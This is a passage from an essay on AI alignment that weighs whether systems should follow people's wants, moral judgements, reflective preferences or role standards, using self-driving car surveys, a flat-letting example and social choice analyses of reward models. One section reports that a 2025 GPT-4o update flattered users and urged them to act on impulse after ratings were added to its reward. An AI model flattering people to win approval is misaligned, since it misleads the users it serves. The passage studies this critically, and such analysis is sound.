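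Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the scenarios gave people only part of the relevant information. Participants imagined being in the car, and may not have considered that when they were on foot, other people's cars would endanger them by protecting their own passengers. Martin and colleagues offer no new data, and full information probably wouldn't remove the conflict. Someone who remembers that she is also a pedestrian has a reason to want other people's cars to minimise deaths, but she can still want her own car to protect her, because it is unlikely to be the one that hits her.

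Later studies only partly match the original result. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China whether they would design and whether they would buy several kinds of car. Of these, 56 per cent would design a car that minimises deaths and 44 per cent would buy one. For a car that protects its owner, the figures were 39 and 42 per cent, so people were about equally willing to buy either car. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues found in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018) that people in driving dilemmas were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves.

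The most popular car in Sui's survey was a hybrid, which 84 per cent would design and 77 per cent would buy. The hybrid protects its owner when it must choose between the owner and pedestrians, and saves the larger number when only pedestrians are at risk. In the dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues studied, it would therefore do the same as the owner-protecting car. The hybrid may be more popular partly because of wording, since the survey described the owner-protecting car as directly sacrificing pedestrians. The survey also presented the hybrid last, after people had considered the less attractive options. If the wording did matter, people in China may want protection about as much as the Americans did, but dislike choosing it when it is described that way.

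### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

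Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good too. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly identify flattery as a problem, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI put the users' positive response ahead of the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

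This is weaker evidence of a conflict than the car surveys, because the ratings and the doubts came from different people. Nobody asked the users whether a chatbot ought to flatter them, and a tester's sense that something is off may be a reaction rather than a judgement. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback when it decided to withdraw the update, so this was not simply a case of the experts being right and the users wrong. The episode does show that a developer can raise its system's ratings by giving people something they like, and then conclude that the system should not have been doing it.

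### Six things a system could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with. It mainly considers one person and one system, so we assume for now that the letting system serves only Maya.

| Target | What the system does | Maya's list |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Whichever list she asks for |
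| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | The same, without absurd side effects |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Maya first |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Probably Maya first |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Maya first, if the flat suits her |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | By date, on her view |

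Only the last target depends directly on a judgement about what the system ought to do. Gabriel favours principles based on such judgements, partly because a principle can incorporate the other targets. For example, it can require a system to follow instructions unless doing so would harm somebody.

### Following preferences

One argument for following preferences is that it avoids giving anyone moral authority over anyone else. Designers who override what people want in order to do what is right have to say whose view of right they are using. If they follow preferences, they can still take Maya's judgement into account to the extent that she wants the system to act on it, and weigh that want against her wish to be first and the wishes of the other applicants.

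But Maya's judgement is partly about how much her wish should count. She thinks that wanting to be first gives an applicant no claim to be first. Suppose the system gives her judgement a weight of 2 and her wish a weight of 9, and so puts her first. It has then contradicted her judgement, rather than given it a small influence, because it has treated an applicant's wish to be first as a reason to put her first.

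Gabriel adds that people have preferences for things that harm them, and preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. A tenant whom agencies have turned down for years may stop hoping for a flat with proper heating. If a system goes by what she now wants, it will keep offering her poorly heated flats.

If every buyer gets the protective car she prefers, everyone has to walk on streets full of cars that would kill pedestrians to save their passengers. Many buyers would prefer that other people's cars did not work that way. A defender of preferences can fairly reply that the carmaker should have asked about and counted those preferences too. But then purchases are the wrong data even for someone who cares only about preferences.

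Even a carmaker who shares the majority's moral judgement has a reason to consider what people will buy. In a survey of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 if no law required the car to minimise deaths, and 21 if one did. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law might delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year and self-driving cars cause a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. If cars that protect their passengers take over 60 per cent of the driving, human drivers cause 40 deaths and self-driving cars cause 6, for a total of 46. If cars that minimise deaths take over only 20 per cent, at least 80 people die, because human drivers still do the rest of the driving. The shares are invented, and what people told a survey in 2015 may be a poor guide to what they will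 buy. Still, someone who judges that a car ought to sacrifice its passenger can consistently judge that the carmaker ought to sell one that doesn't.

### Following judgements

The argument for following judgements is that the designers want to know what the system should do. Maya's judgement is her opinion on that question, and her wish to be first is not. Similarly, a court asks jurors to give the verdict they judge correct, even if they would enjoy a different one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. A developer could not tell from this whether the users think, all things considered, that the chatbot should write them.

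The main objection to following people's judgements is that they can be mistaken, sometimes more badly than their wants. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck thinks he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this a standard example of a person whose sympathy is better than his conscience. A system that followed Huck's judgement would have turned Jim in.

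Self-interest can also influence people's answers when they are asked for a judgement. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, told 325 people, most of them young women, to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, then asked how the car should act, which is a question about judgement. Those who imagined being a passenger were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing. Across the experiments, most people in all three positions still favoured sacrificing one passenger when that would save several others. In a further experiment, the researchers found no sign that people said this only to look good. So self-interest seems to bias people's judgements but not to determine them entirely.

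A more radical doubt concerns where moral judgements come from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it. According to an *evolutionary debunking argument*, our moral beliefs are similarly unjustified, since natural selection shaped them because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and would have done so whether or not they were true.

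Some debunking arguments apply to all moral beliefs and others only to particular ones. Maya's belief that people who apply earlier should come first may be vulnerable to the narrower kind, because evolution may have favoured ideas of fairness that made cooperation easier. Her wish to be first doubtless has evolutionary origins too, but on most theories a wish does not represent anything as true, so there is nothing to debunk. On the desire-as-belief theory, however, her wish is a belief that she has reason to get herself to the top, and a debunker can ask whether that belief is justified.

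A narrow debunking argument might even support the majority's judgement about the car. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. If they are right, a passenger should be suspicious of any belief that her own life matters more than ten others.

Debunking arguments broad enough to undermine all normative judgements don't support following preferences instead, because "A system should satisfy people's wants" is also a normative judgement. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the soundness of debunking arguments is extremely controversial, but they point out that even an unsound argument can matter if it reasonably lowers designers' confidence in a moral view. This is a reason to hold judgements more tentatively, and perhaps to avoid building a system that can never revise them, but it doesn't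 make Maya's wish to be first a better guide.

### Following what people would want on reflection

If both wants and judgements can be mistaken, designers might look for what people would want after correcting their mistakes. This could unite wants and judgements if Michael Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem* is right. Smith holds that to judge that one ought to do something is, roughly, to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. A fully rational person, in Smith's sense, has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires.

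The fully rational self is supposed to be an adviser, not necessarily an example to copy. Smith discusses Gary Watson's case of a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. As he is, he might hit the man if he went over, so his fully rational self would want him to keep away.

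Smith also thinks that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. If so, Maya's judgement about the system is a belief about what everyone, including her, would want done in its position if they were fully rational. A learner that could find out what fully rational people would want could check whether her judgement was true. If her judgement differed from what they would want, it would be wrong, and the designers would have no reason to follow it.

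It is hard to see how the learner could find this out. Maya's wish to be first does not rest on a false belief, since she knows that others applied before her. More information about the flat might only make her want it more. Gabriel cites Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and good at choosing means to her ends, whatever those ends are. A stronger notion of rationality might rule out wanting an unfair advantage, but the designers would then have to make their own normative judgements about which wants are irrational.

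David Lewis gave a different account of valuing in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), where he took valuing something to be wanting to want it. An addict may desire a drug but not value it, because he wishes he did not desire it. For Lewis, something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible.

This works well for the addict but less well for Maya. She is not ashamed of hoping to be first and may not want to lose that hope, even though she thinks the system ought to disappoint it. The car is a clearer example. A father may judge that cars ought to minimise deaths and still want his own car to protect his daughter. He would probably be horrified to find that he had stopped wanting this. He wants to have this preference, even though it conflicts with his judgement about cars.

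In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a very powerful AI system should aim to carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he does not know that the diamond is in box B. Fred really wants box B. Yudkowsky extended this idea to what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The system would extrapolate people's wishes in the way they want, and would act only where the improved wishes agreed well enough.

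That last condition brings the original problem back. Suppose Maya wants the system to extrapolate her in a way that keeps her attached to her own interests, but thinks it ought to extrapolate everyone impartially. The designers must again choose between her preference and her judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people do not change only by learning things. Someone may take up a new way of life and come to care about different things, without her later preferences being better informed than her earlier ones. An extrapolation would then have to favour one version of her over the other.

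Idealisation is more useful for correcting particular mistakes. A user might stop wanting ChatGPT's praise for her business plan if she learned that it would have praised whatever she had written. Maya might change her mind about the date order if she heard about applicants who work at night. In these cases a new fact changes the want or the judgement, and the designers can check that fact. If Maya knows all the relevant facts and still has both the want and the judgement, the conflict remains.

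### Following the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that neither the wants nor the unconstrained moral opinions of individuals should be the target. They reject four theses, which together make up the preferentist approach:

1. People act, more or less, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as they can, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be a rational agent is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and assess AI systems by that standard.
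3. To be aligned with one person, a system should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can.
4. To be aligned with several people, a system should satisfy their combined preferences as far as it can.

They still see a place for learning from preferences. A reward function may be good enough for planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade comfort against time. For systems with wider responsibilities, they propose *normative standards* suited to the system's social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on. They also think much existing training already works this way, because annotators who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless are applying a standard, and the preferences they record are only evidence of it.

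The strongest reason for this proposal is that the same want can deserve different treatment from different systems. A system that ranks applicants for the agency should give no weight to Maya's wish to be first. If she has her own AI assistant, it should take the wish seriously and help her write the best honest application she can. People already draw this distinction between a judge and a barrister. Designers will miss this distinction if they ask only whether a system should follow preferences or judgements.

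Roles also help to explain what was wrong with the GPT-4o update. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant does not manipulate people and respects their values, which can take priority over their immediate requests. A chatbot that urges people to act on impulse falls short of this even if they give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it that a model had to pass before release.

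It is harder to say how the people affected could agree on a standard when each has something to gain. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant. Some positions were much better than others. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or maximise the total harvest. One group chose before they knew their own positions, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a *veil of ignorance*, and the other chose after learning them.

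Those behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues then moved people to new positions and asked them to choose again. In a study of 890 people, among those who had chosen to help the worst off but would now gain by switching, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, against 30 per cent of those who had known their positions. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching, about three in ten kept to it in either group.

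This is some evidence that people can choose a principle for an AI system that they will still accept when it works against them. But the game had low stakes. The veil also had no significant effect in a smaller study that labelled the principles only "A" and "B", so people may have been responding partly to the words "most disadvantaged" in the description.

If the letting agency asked people to choose a rule before they knew when they would apply, they might not choose date order. Some would worry about being the person who works at night and might prefer a lottery or priority for people in urgent need. A fair agreement could therefore go against Maya's judgement as well as her wish.

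*Moral Decision Making* also discusses a veil-of-ignorance version of the car case, by Huang and colleagues, in which each participant has an equal chance of being any of the ten people involved. A participant has a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the car swerves and a 9 in 10 chance if it does not. The paper rightly criticises the instruction to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". Under that instruction, choosing to swerve shows only that people prefer the smaller risk to themselves, not that they think the choice is fair.

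Some roles already have official standards. Mayer and colleagues report that an ethics commission of the German transport ministry held that a car must not save people who create the risk of an accident, such as its passengers, by sacrificing people who did not create it. This standard counts against the protective car without relying on the number of lives saved. But buyers, who were not on the commission, may refuse to pay for a car that follows it.

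The main objection to role standards is that a role can be unjust or badly defined. A system that met the standards of an aggressive debt collector would not be doing what it ought to do. If the standards count only when everyone affected could reasonably accept them, the designers need a view about what is reasonable. They also rarely have time to get everyone's agreement. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes that systems estimate what people would agree to, using quick rules of thumb where a fuller estimate would take too much effort. This makes the approach more practical, but a system may then follow an agreement that nobody has made.

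### Asking before acting

A system could also treat the conflict as a reason to ask. Asking Maya helped the flat-hunting assistant because it was unsure whether she cared more about a short journey or a quiet street, but here the system may already know both her wish and her judgement. If it asks which of the two it ought to follow, she will presumably say her judgement, because the question is about what it ought to do. If it asks which she would like it to follow, she may say her wish. The designers would still have to decide which question the system should ask, and neither answer would settle that.

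Asking is more useful when the system is unsure what a person's earlier answer meant, or when someone else can notice a mistake. Dale and Saad recommend training systems to seek a human overseer's approval before any high-stakes action, because a powerful system persuaded by a bad argument might do irreversible harm, while one that is too slow to revise its values can usually be corrected later. If the letting system came across an argument that fairness is an evolutionary illusion, it should tell the agency before changing the list.

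They also suggest a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which would act only when enough of its members agreed. So far this is mainly a proposal for experiments, and it relies on the assumption that doing nothing for a while is safer than acting. The agency can usually leave a flat empty for another day while somebody checks the list, although the delay may be hard on an applicant with nowhere to live. But the car will kill ten people if it stays on course, and there is no time to consult anyone.

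A carmaker could ask its customers in advance, perhaps by letting each owner choose a setting. It would then have to decide whether to ask an owner what she wants for her own car or how all cars ought to behave, and whether pedestrians get a say. Asking can better inform a decision, but whoever chooses the question and whom to ask has already made part of that decision.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o update. It committed to blocking a release over testers' bad impressions, even when the tests with users look good. Testers can therefore veto a release, but they don't decide how the model behaves. The rule is sensible when waiting does little harm, because users lose only a few weeks of a model they might have liked.

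### Whether facts about people can settle the matter

David Hume remarked that writers on morals often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Gabriel applies this to value learning. He argues that no matter how much a system learns about what people choose or believe, it cannot conclude from this alone that it ought to act accordingly, because people could be mistaken. The argument applies to Maya's judgement as much as to her wish. If Maya thinks that the system ought to rank by date, it does not follow that the system ought to do so.

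Idealised wants don't avoid the problem, since what people would want after reflection is also a matter of fact. Smith could reply that this fact is what makes a judgement true, but his analysis is disputed, and designers would need to be convinced of it first. An agreement doesn't avoid the problem either, because knowing that people agreed to a rule doesn't settle whether a system ought to follow it.

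The best reply is that designers need a rule they can defend to the people it affects, not one derived from the facts. They can use facts about those people as part of the defence. Gabriel takes this view himself. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. The agency might adopt the premise that a system for sharing out flats should follow a rule that applicants would accept before knowing their place in the queue. That premise would make evidence about what applicants think relevant.

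"Defensible" and "fair" are themselves normative words, so the designers have only moved their moral assumption elsewhere. This is an objection only to those who hoped to avoid making one. A system that simply satisfies preferences also depends on a moral assumption, that it ought to satisfy them, and its designers may never have stated it.

If the agency states its premise openly, Maya can challenge it. She could complain that the agency never consulted the people who work at night, or that it used date order only because dates were easy to sort. She cannot reasonably complain that the system ignored her wish to be first, since she agrees that the wish gave her no claim.

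## Counting many people's judgements as wants or as evidence

Suppose the letting agency asks 101 former applicants how its system ought to rank people, and 60 say by date while 41 say by lottery. If these answers are wants, each person has a claim to some satisfaction, and it matters how strongly each person wants their rule. The 41 lose something if the agency ignores them, so it might compromise by allocating two flats in five by lottery. If the answers are beliefs about which rule is fair, each is evidence, and it matters how likely each person is to be right. The 41 may be wrong, in which case the compromise uses an unfair rule for two flats in five.

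### Judgements as evidence

The best-known argument for trusting a majority's beliefs is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge independently has a probability of 0.6 of choosing it. A majority of three judges is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which gives a total probability of 0.648. With 101 judges, the expected number of correct answers is about 61, and the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time because the number seldom falls below 51.

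The theorem assumes that every judge is equally likely to be right, that this probability is above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). If the probability were 0.4, the majority of 101 judges would be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot prevents people from copying each other's votes, but they may still have read the same newspapers. Suppose the applicants' shared information is accurate 75 per cent of the time, and each applicant is right with probability 0.7 when it is accurate and 0.3 when it is misleading. Each applicant is still right 60 per cent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6). But the majority of a large group will almost always be right when the information is accurate and wrong when it is misleading, so it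 will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and adding more people will not improve on that.

A shared interest can weaken the evidence from many people's judgements, just as shared information can. If the agency surveys only people who got a flat under the date rule, they may all be inclined to think the rule fair. The problem is more extreme for a developer who collects 101 verdicts from one language model, because whatever causes an error in one verdict will probably cause errors in the others.

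Discussion makes annotators' answers less independent, but it may also make each answer more reliable. Coyne notes that when Anthropic collected ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, it ran a Slack channel for talking over hard cases, and he thinks this diluted the annotators' own judgements. But someone who hears about applicants working nights in such a discussion has a better basis for her judgement.

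If some judges are more reliable than others, a simple majority vote wastes information. Someone who is right with probability 0.9 provides evidence of 9 to 1 for her answer, since 0.9/0.1 = 9. Someone who is right with probability 0.6 provides evidence of only 1.5 to 1. Five such people who disagree with her provide 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the agency should still follow her unless a sixth joins them.

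Such an expert is much harder to find on fairness than on drug dosages, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to test her against. The philosopher David Estlund grants that some citizens may be better judges than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded from a decision could rightly object. An agency that gave extra weight to philosophers' views would face the same objection.

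The evidence reading also needs there to be a correct answer. Cognitivism alone doesn't guarantee one, as error theorists would point out. But the correct answer doesn't have to be independent of all human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it might depend on standards a society has already constructed, provided that the vote itself does not create them.

### Judgements as wants

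The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that some wants should not count at all. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises his distinction between a *personal preference*, which is about what I do or get, and an *external preference*, which is about what other people do or get. Dworkin thought that equal respect for people requires us to count only personal preferences, because counting external ones amounts to double counting.

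Suppose two patients want the same treatment equally, there is only enough for one, and three bystanders think the first patient ought to have it. If we count all five attitudes as wants of equal strength, the first patient wins by four to one, but only because the bystanders took her side. If their view came from racial prejudice, counting it would let the prejudice decide who gets treated.

H. L. A. Hart replied that this is not double counting, because each bystander is a separate person and counts once. He is right about the count, but the second patient can still complain that she was passed over for treatment because she was less popular, which has nothing to do with how much either patient would benefit.

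In a letter to The New York Review of Books about Dworkin's argument, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that the case for welfare programmes, or for any charity, must also depend on external preferences. This seems too strong, because the people who would receive the benefits want them for themselves, which is a personal preference. A donor's wish to give away her own money is also partly personal, since it is partly about what she does. But Winger is right to raise the case of voters who will neither pay for a programme nor benefit from it. If their support is only an external preference, Dworkin would have us ignore it, although many people would think it a respectable reason for a government to act.

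The evidence reading explains why the bystanders' support might matter. If they believe that the first patient ought to have the treatment, perhaps because she has waited longer, their belief is some evidence that she ought to. The patients' own wishes are not evidence, since wanting a treatment doesn't make it more likely that one ought to get it. If we start undecided and the three bystanders are independent and each right with probability 0.6, we should be about 77 per cent confident that they are right (each multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives about 3.4 to 1). If they are all repeating one nurse's remark, we should be only about as confident as the nurse's word alone would make us. If they are the first patient's friends and would have supported her whatever the facts, their support is no evidence at all. The score would be four to one in all three cases.

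### Ethical and subjective preferences

The economist John Harsanyi drew a related distinction in 1955. A person's *subjective preferences* are the ones she actually has, whatever they are based on. Her *ethical preferences* are the ones she has when she makes herself judge impartially, as if she were equally likely to be any of the people affected. Maya's wish to be first is a subjective preference, and her view that the system ought to rank by date looks like an ethical one.

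For Harsanyi, the impartial view leads to a formula. If Uᵢ is how well a ranking satisfies person *i*, and there are *n* people, then someone with an equal chance of being each of them should choose the ranking with the highest average:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n

Only subjective preferences go into this formula. Maya's ethical preference is, in effect, her estimate of which ranking makes W highest. If an agency included ethical preferences too, it would be adding people's estimates of the total to the total.

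This distinction does not completely answer Dworkin. Harsanyi's subjective preferences could include concern for other people, so a bystander's affection for the first patient would still count. Harsanyi later agreed that external preferences should be left out.

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler describes how the observer is supposed to rank possible lives by imagining herself in each person's place, and objects that Harsanyi ignored the limits of personal identity. Maya may be unable to be the kind of person whose life she is trying to assess. Gibbard faced much the same difficulty with plans for being Jeff.

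Harsanyi also supposed that different observers would reach the same ranking if they knew enough. If so, when two people's ethical preferences conflict, at least one of them lacks some relevant knowledge, and a learner should treat what Harsanyi calls preferences as evidence. Proving that judgements are like desires would therefore not settle whether to count them as wants or as evidence.

### Pricing what citizens think

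The philosopher Mark Sagoff made a similar complaint about cost-benefit analysis, in which economists estimate how much people would pay to get or avoid a policy and add up the amounts. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had been to the valley or expected to go while it stayed wild. Many more would have liked to visit the resort, but almost all the students thought the government was wrong to allow it.

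As consumers, the students wanted the resort, but as citizens they judged that nobody ought to build it. An economist could ask how much they would pay to keep Disney out and compare that with what skiers would pay for lift tickets. Sagoff calls this a category mistake, because the students were making a claim about what the country ought to do. They could defend that claim with reasons and might be wrong about it, so the right response was to examine their reasons. Sagoff adds that economists don't expect anyone to assess their policy advice by how much the economists themselves would pay to see it adopted.

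Economists usually reply that they measure what people would give up for something and don't need to ask why. Someone who would pay £50 to protect a valley she will never visit values its protection, whether her motive is moral or not, and leaving her out would bias the result towards the skiers. They also point out that governments can't avoid trade-offs. Money spent protecting a valley can't be spent on a hospital, so any decision implies a price, and it is better to state that price openly.

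The reply is right that Sagoff's argument does not remove the need to make trade-offs, but this does not justify adding up what people would pay to have their judgements prevail. A rich student can offer more than a poor one, but her wealth doesn't make her more likely to be right about Mineral King. Some people asked to price a moral objection refuse to name a figure, and analysts commonly discard their answers as protests, which removes some of the firmest judgements from the data. Some economists have also had doubts. Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that including what people would pay out of sympathy for others leads to double counting, which is close to Dworkin's objection.

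### Majorities that contradict themselves

If judgements are beliefs, they also have logical connections, and a majority vote can break them. Suppose the agency asks a panel of three people about the date order:

| | Does it shut out people who work nights? | If it does, ought the system to avoid it? | Ought the system to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
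| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Most members believe that the date order shuts out night workers, most believe that the system ought to avoid the order if it shuts them out, and most believe that the system need not avoid it. At least one of these majority views must be false.

The agency can take the majority's answers to the first two questions and draw the conclusion itself, or it can ask only the last question. Condorcet's reasoning can favour the first procedure. Suppose the true answer to all three questions is yes, and each of 101 people has a 0.6 probability of answering each of the first two correctly, with all these answers independent. Suppose also that people accept the conclusion if and only if they accept both reasons for it. Each person then accepts the conclusion with probability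 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The majority will be right on each of the first two questions about 98 per cent of the time, but right about the conclusion less than 1 per cent of the time.

The result is less lopsided when the date order is in fact acceptable, because people can then reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. But it is still a strong argument for collecting people's reasons along with their verdicts if the verdicts are to serve as evidence. The same risk would arise if a developer asked the public to vote separately on each of a chatbot's principles, since a majority could approve principles that cannot all be followed at once.

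### What alignment methods assume

Developers who train a reward model on many annotators' comparisons also have to combine the annotators' answers, though they may not describe it that way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey recent work that applies *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, to this step. They point out that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single truth. These methods therefore count the answers as evidence, even when the developer has asked annotators which answer they prefer. Some developers also replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training, which removes the difference between a 51 to 49 vote and a 100 to 0 vote.

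If the annotators do want different things, the reward model still has to favour some of them. Halpern and colleagues show that in an ideal case, where the model has unlimited comparisons and can give every answer any score, it ranks answers by their *Borda score*. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The developer adds a paraphrase of B, which everyone finds slightly worse than B, and nobody changes their mind about A. Answer A still wins 60 per cent of the time against each of the other two. But B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against its paraphrase, so it now ranks first with an average of 70 per cent. This change is unjustified whether the judgements count as wants or as evidence, because the paraphrase has not given anyone a new want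 or any new evidence about A. The problem can arise in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy in the survey gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, though the developer must then decide how to measure resemblance.

Realistic reward models cannot score each answer separately, which can cause a worse failure. The survey describes a proof that a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. The model has to fit all the comparisons with one set of weights, and may get the unanimous one wrong in order to fit the rest. This is a mistake whether the judgements count as wants or as evidence, because a unanimous preference has the strongest claim to be satisfied and is also the strongest evidence a group can provide.

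Most of the improvements that Halpern and colleagues discuss assume that annotators are reporting wants. They suppose that each annotator has a hidden reward function, and commonly assess a system by the average reward it provides. Ordinary comparisons can't reveal that average, even with unlimited data. For example, everyone in one population might prefer A by 0.345 points, while in another 80 per cent prefer A by 1 point and 20 per cent prefer B by 6. By the usual formula, A wins about 58.5 per cent of comparisons in both. But in the second population B is better on average by 0.4 points (0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1), because the minority has a much stronger preference.

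This should worry a developer who counts judgements as wants. The survey reports that asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can, under certain conditions, recover the missing information. The time people take to answer may also help. But if the annotators are judging whether a dosage is safe, the developer needs to know whether the minority is better informed, not how strongly it feels.

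The two readings also call for different responses when annotators persistently disagree. Some of the methods in the survey keep several reward models, chosen so that together they reproduce the annotators' disagreements, and let the system draw on each in turn. This is attractive for story-writing, where it gives a minority its share of the stories. It would be a terrible way to answer questions about dosage, because if the minority is wrong, the system will regularly give patients the wrong answer.

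*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that social choice theory should guide alignment because disagreement is irreducible. They think there is no single true preference to discover, so the task is to find a principled way to combine diverse feedback. This is convincing for wants, but it does not follow for judgements, because people can disagree permanently about a question that has a correct answer. A developer may still need a fair procedure for deciding in the meantime, but her reason for using it would be that nobody can show who is right.

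The survey uses "judgments" and "preferences" for the same data, so it is unclear which of the two its methods combine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think applied methods generally conflate judgements about a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences. They warn that a combined preference may not show what would be best for people or what they would find acceptable.

### Collecting the two kinds of answer separately

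The separate pipelines that Coyne recommends could also keep wants and judgements apart. To learn what applicants want, the agency could ask a representative sample of them which list they would each like for themselves and how much the difference matters to them. It should record the spread of answers, not just the majority's choice. If it accepts Dworkin's argument, it should also leave out wishes about how other applicants fare.

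To learn what the system ought to do, the agency would ask people with nothing to gain a different question, and let them mark several rankings as acceptable. It should ask for their reasons and collect a first answer before any discussion. A varied panel may be more useful here than a representative one. Coyne points out that people in a particular situation often notice harms that outsiders miss, so a panel may need a night worker even if very few applicants work nights. If she raises a problem that nobody else had considered, the agency should examine it rather than let the others outvote her, because she is on the panel to provide that kind of evidence.

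The agency could then use the panel's judgements to decide which rankings are acceptable, and the applicants' wants to choose among those. It would count Maya's preference for drawing lots among people who applied on the same day, but not her wish to be first. Someone has to decide to give judgements this priority over wants. Coyne observes that the decision about how to resolve such conflicts can be left to the designers, to people with relevant knowledge, or to a representative body with the authority to make it.

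## Whether a system that learns the judgement acquires the motive

If the agency trains its ranking system on the panel's judgements about fairness, the system might learn to *predict* how the panel would rate a new list. It might also come to *judge* for itself that it ought to rank by date. And it might *act* on that judgement, even when a different list would better serve its other aims. People can do one of these without the next. Maya's brother may be able to predict her verdict on any list without agreeing with it, and Maya could overstate her income while thinking it wrong.

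Developers have mostly measured how well models predict people's moral judgements. In tests of Delphi, for example, human checkers agreed with most of its verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models reproduced the spread of human verdicts only where most people agreed. Even if a better model could also predict how people divide over hard cases, it wouldn't follow that the model thinks anything right or wrong.

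### Predicting a judgement and making one

Conativists hold that a judgement about what one ought to do is a desire. On this view, a system with no desire to rank by date doesn't judge that it ought to, however well it predicts what Maya and the panel will say. An anthropologist can likewise know exactly what a society forbids without objecting to any of it.

Internalists who think that judgements are beliefs can say something similar. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, describe how internalists treat psychopaths, who can tell right from wrong but apparently don't care. On the internalist view, a psychopath who calls an act wrong uses the word in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call wrong. This claim is contentious when made about a human being, but much more natural when made about a machine that learned the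 word from other people's verdicts.

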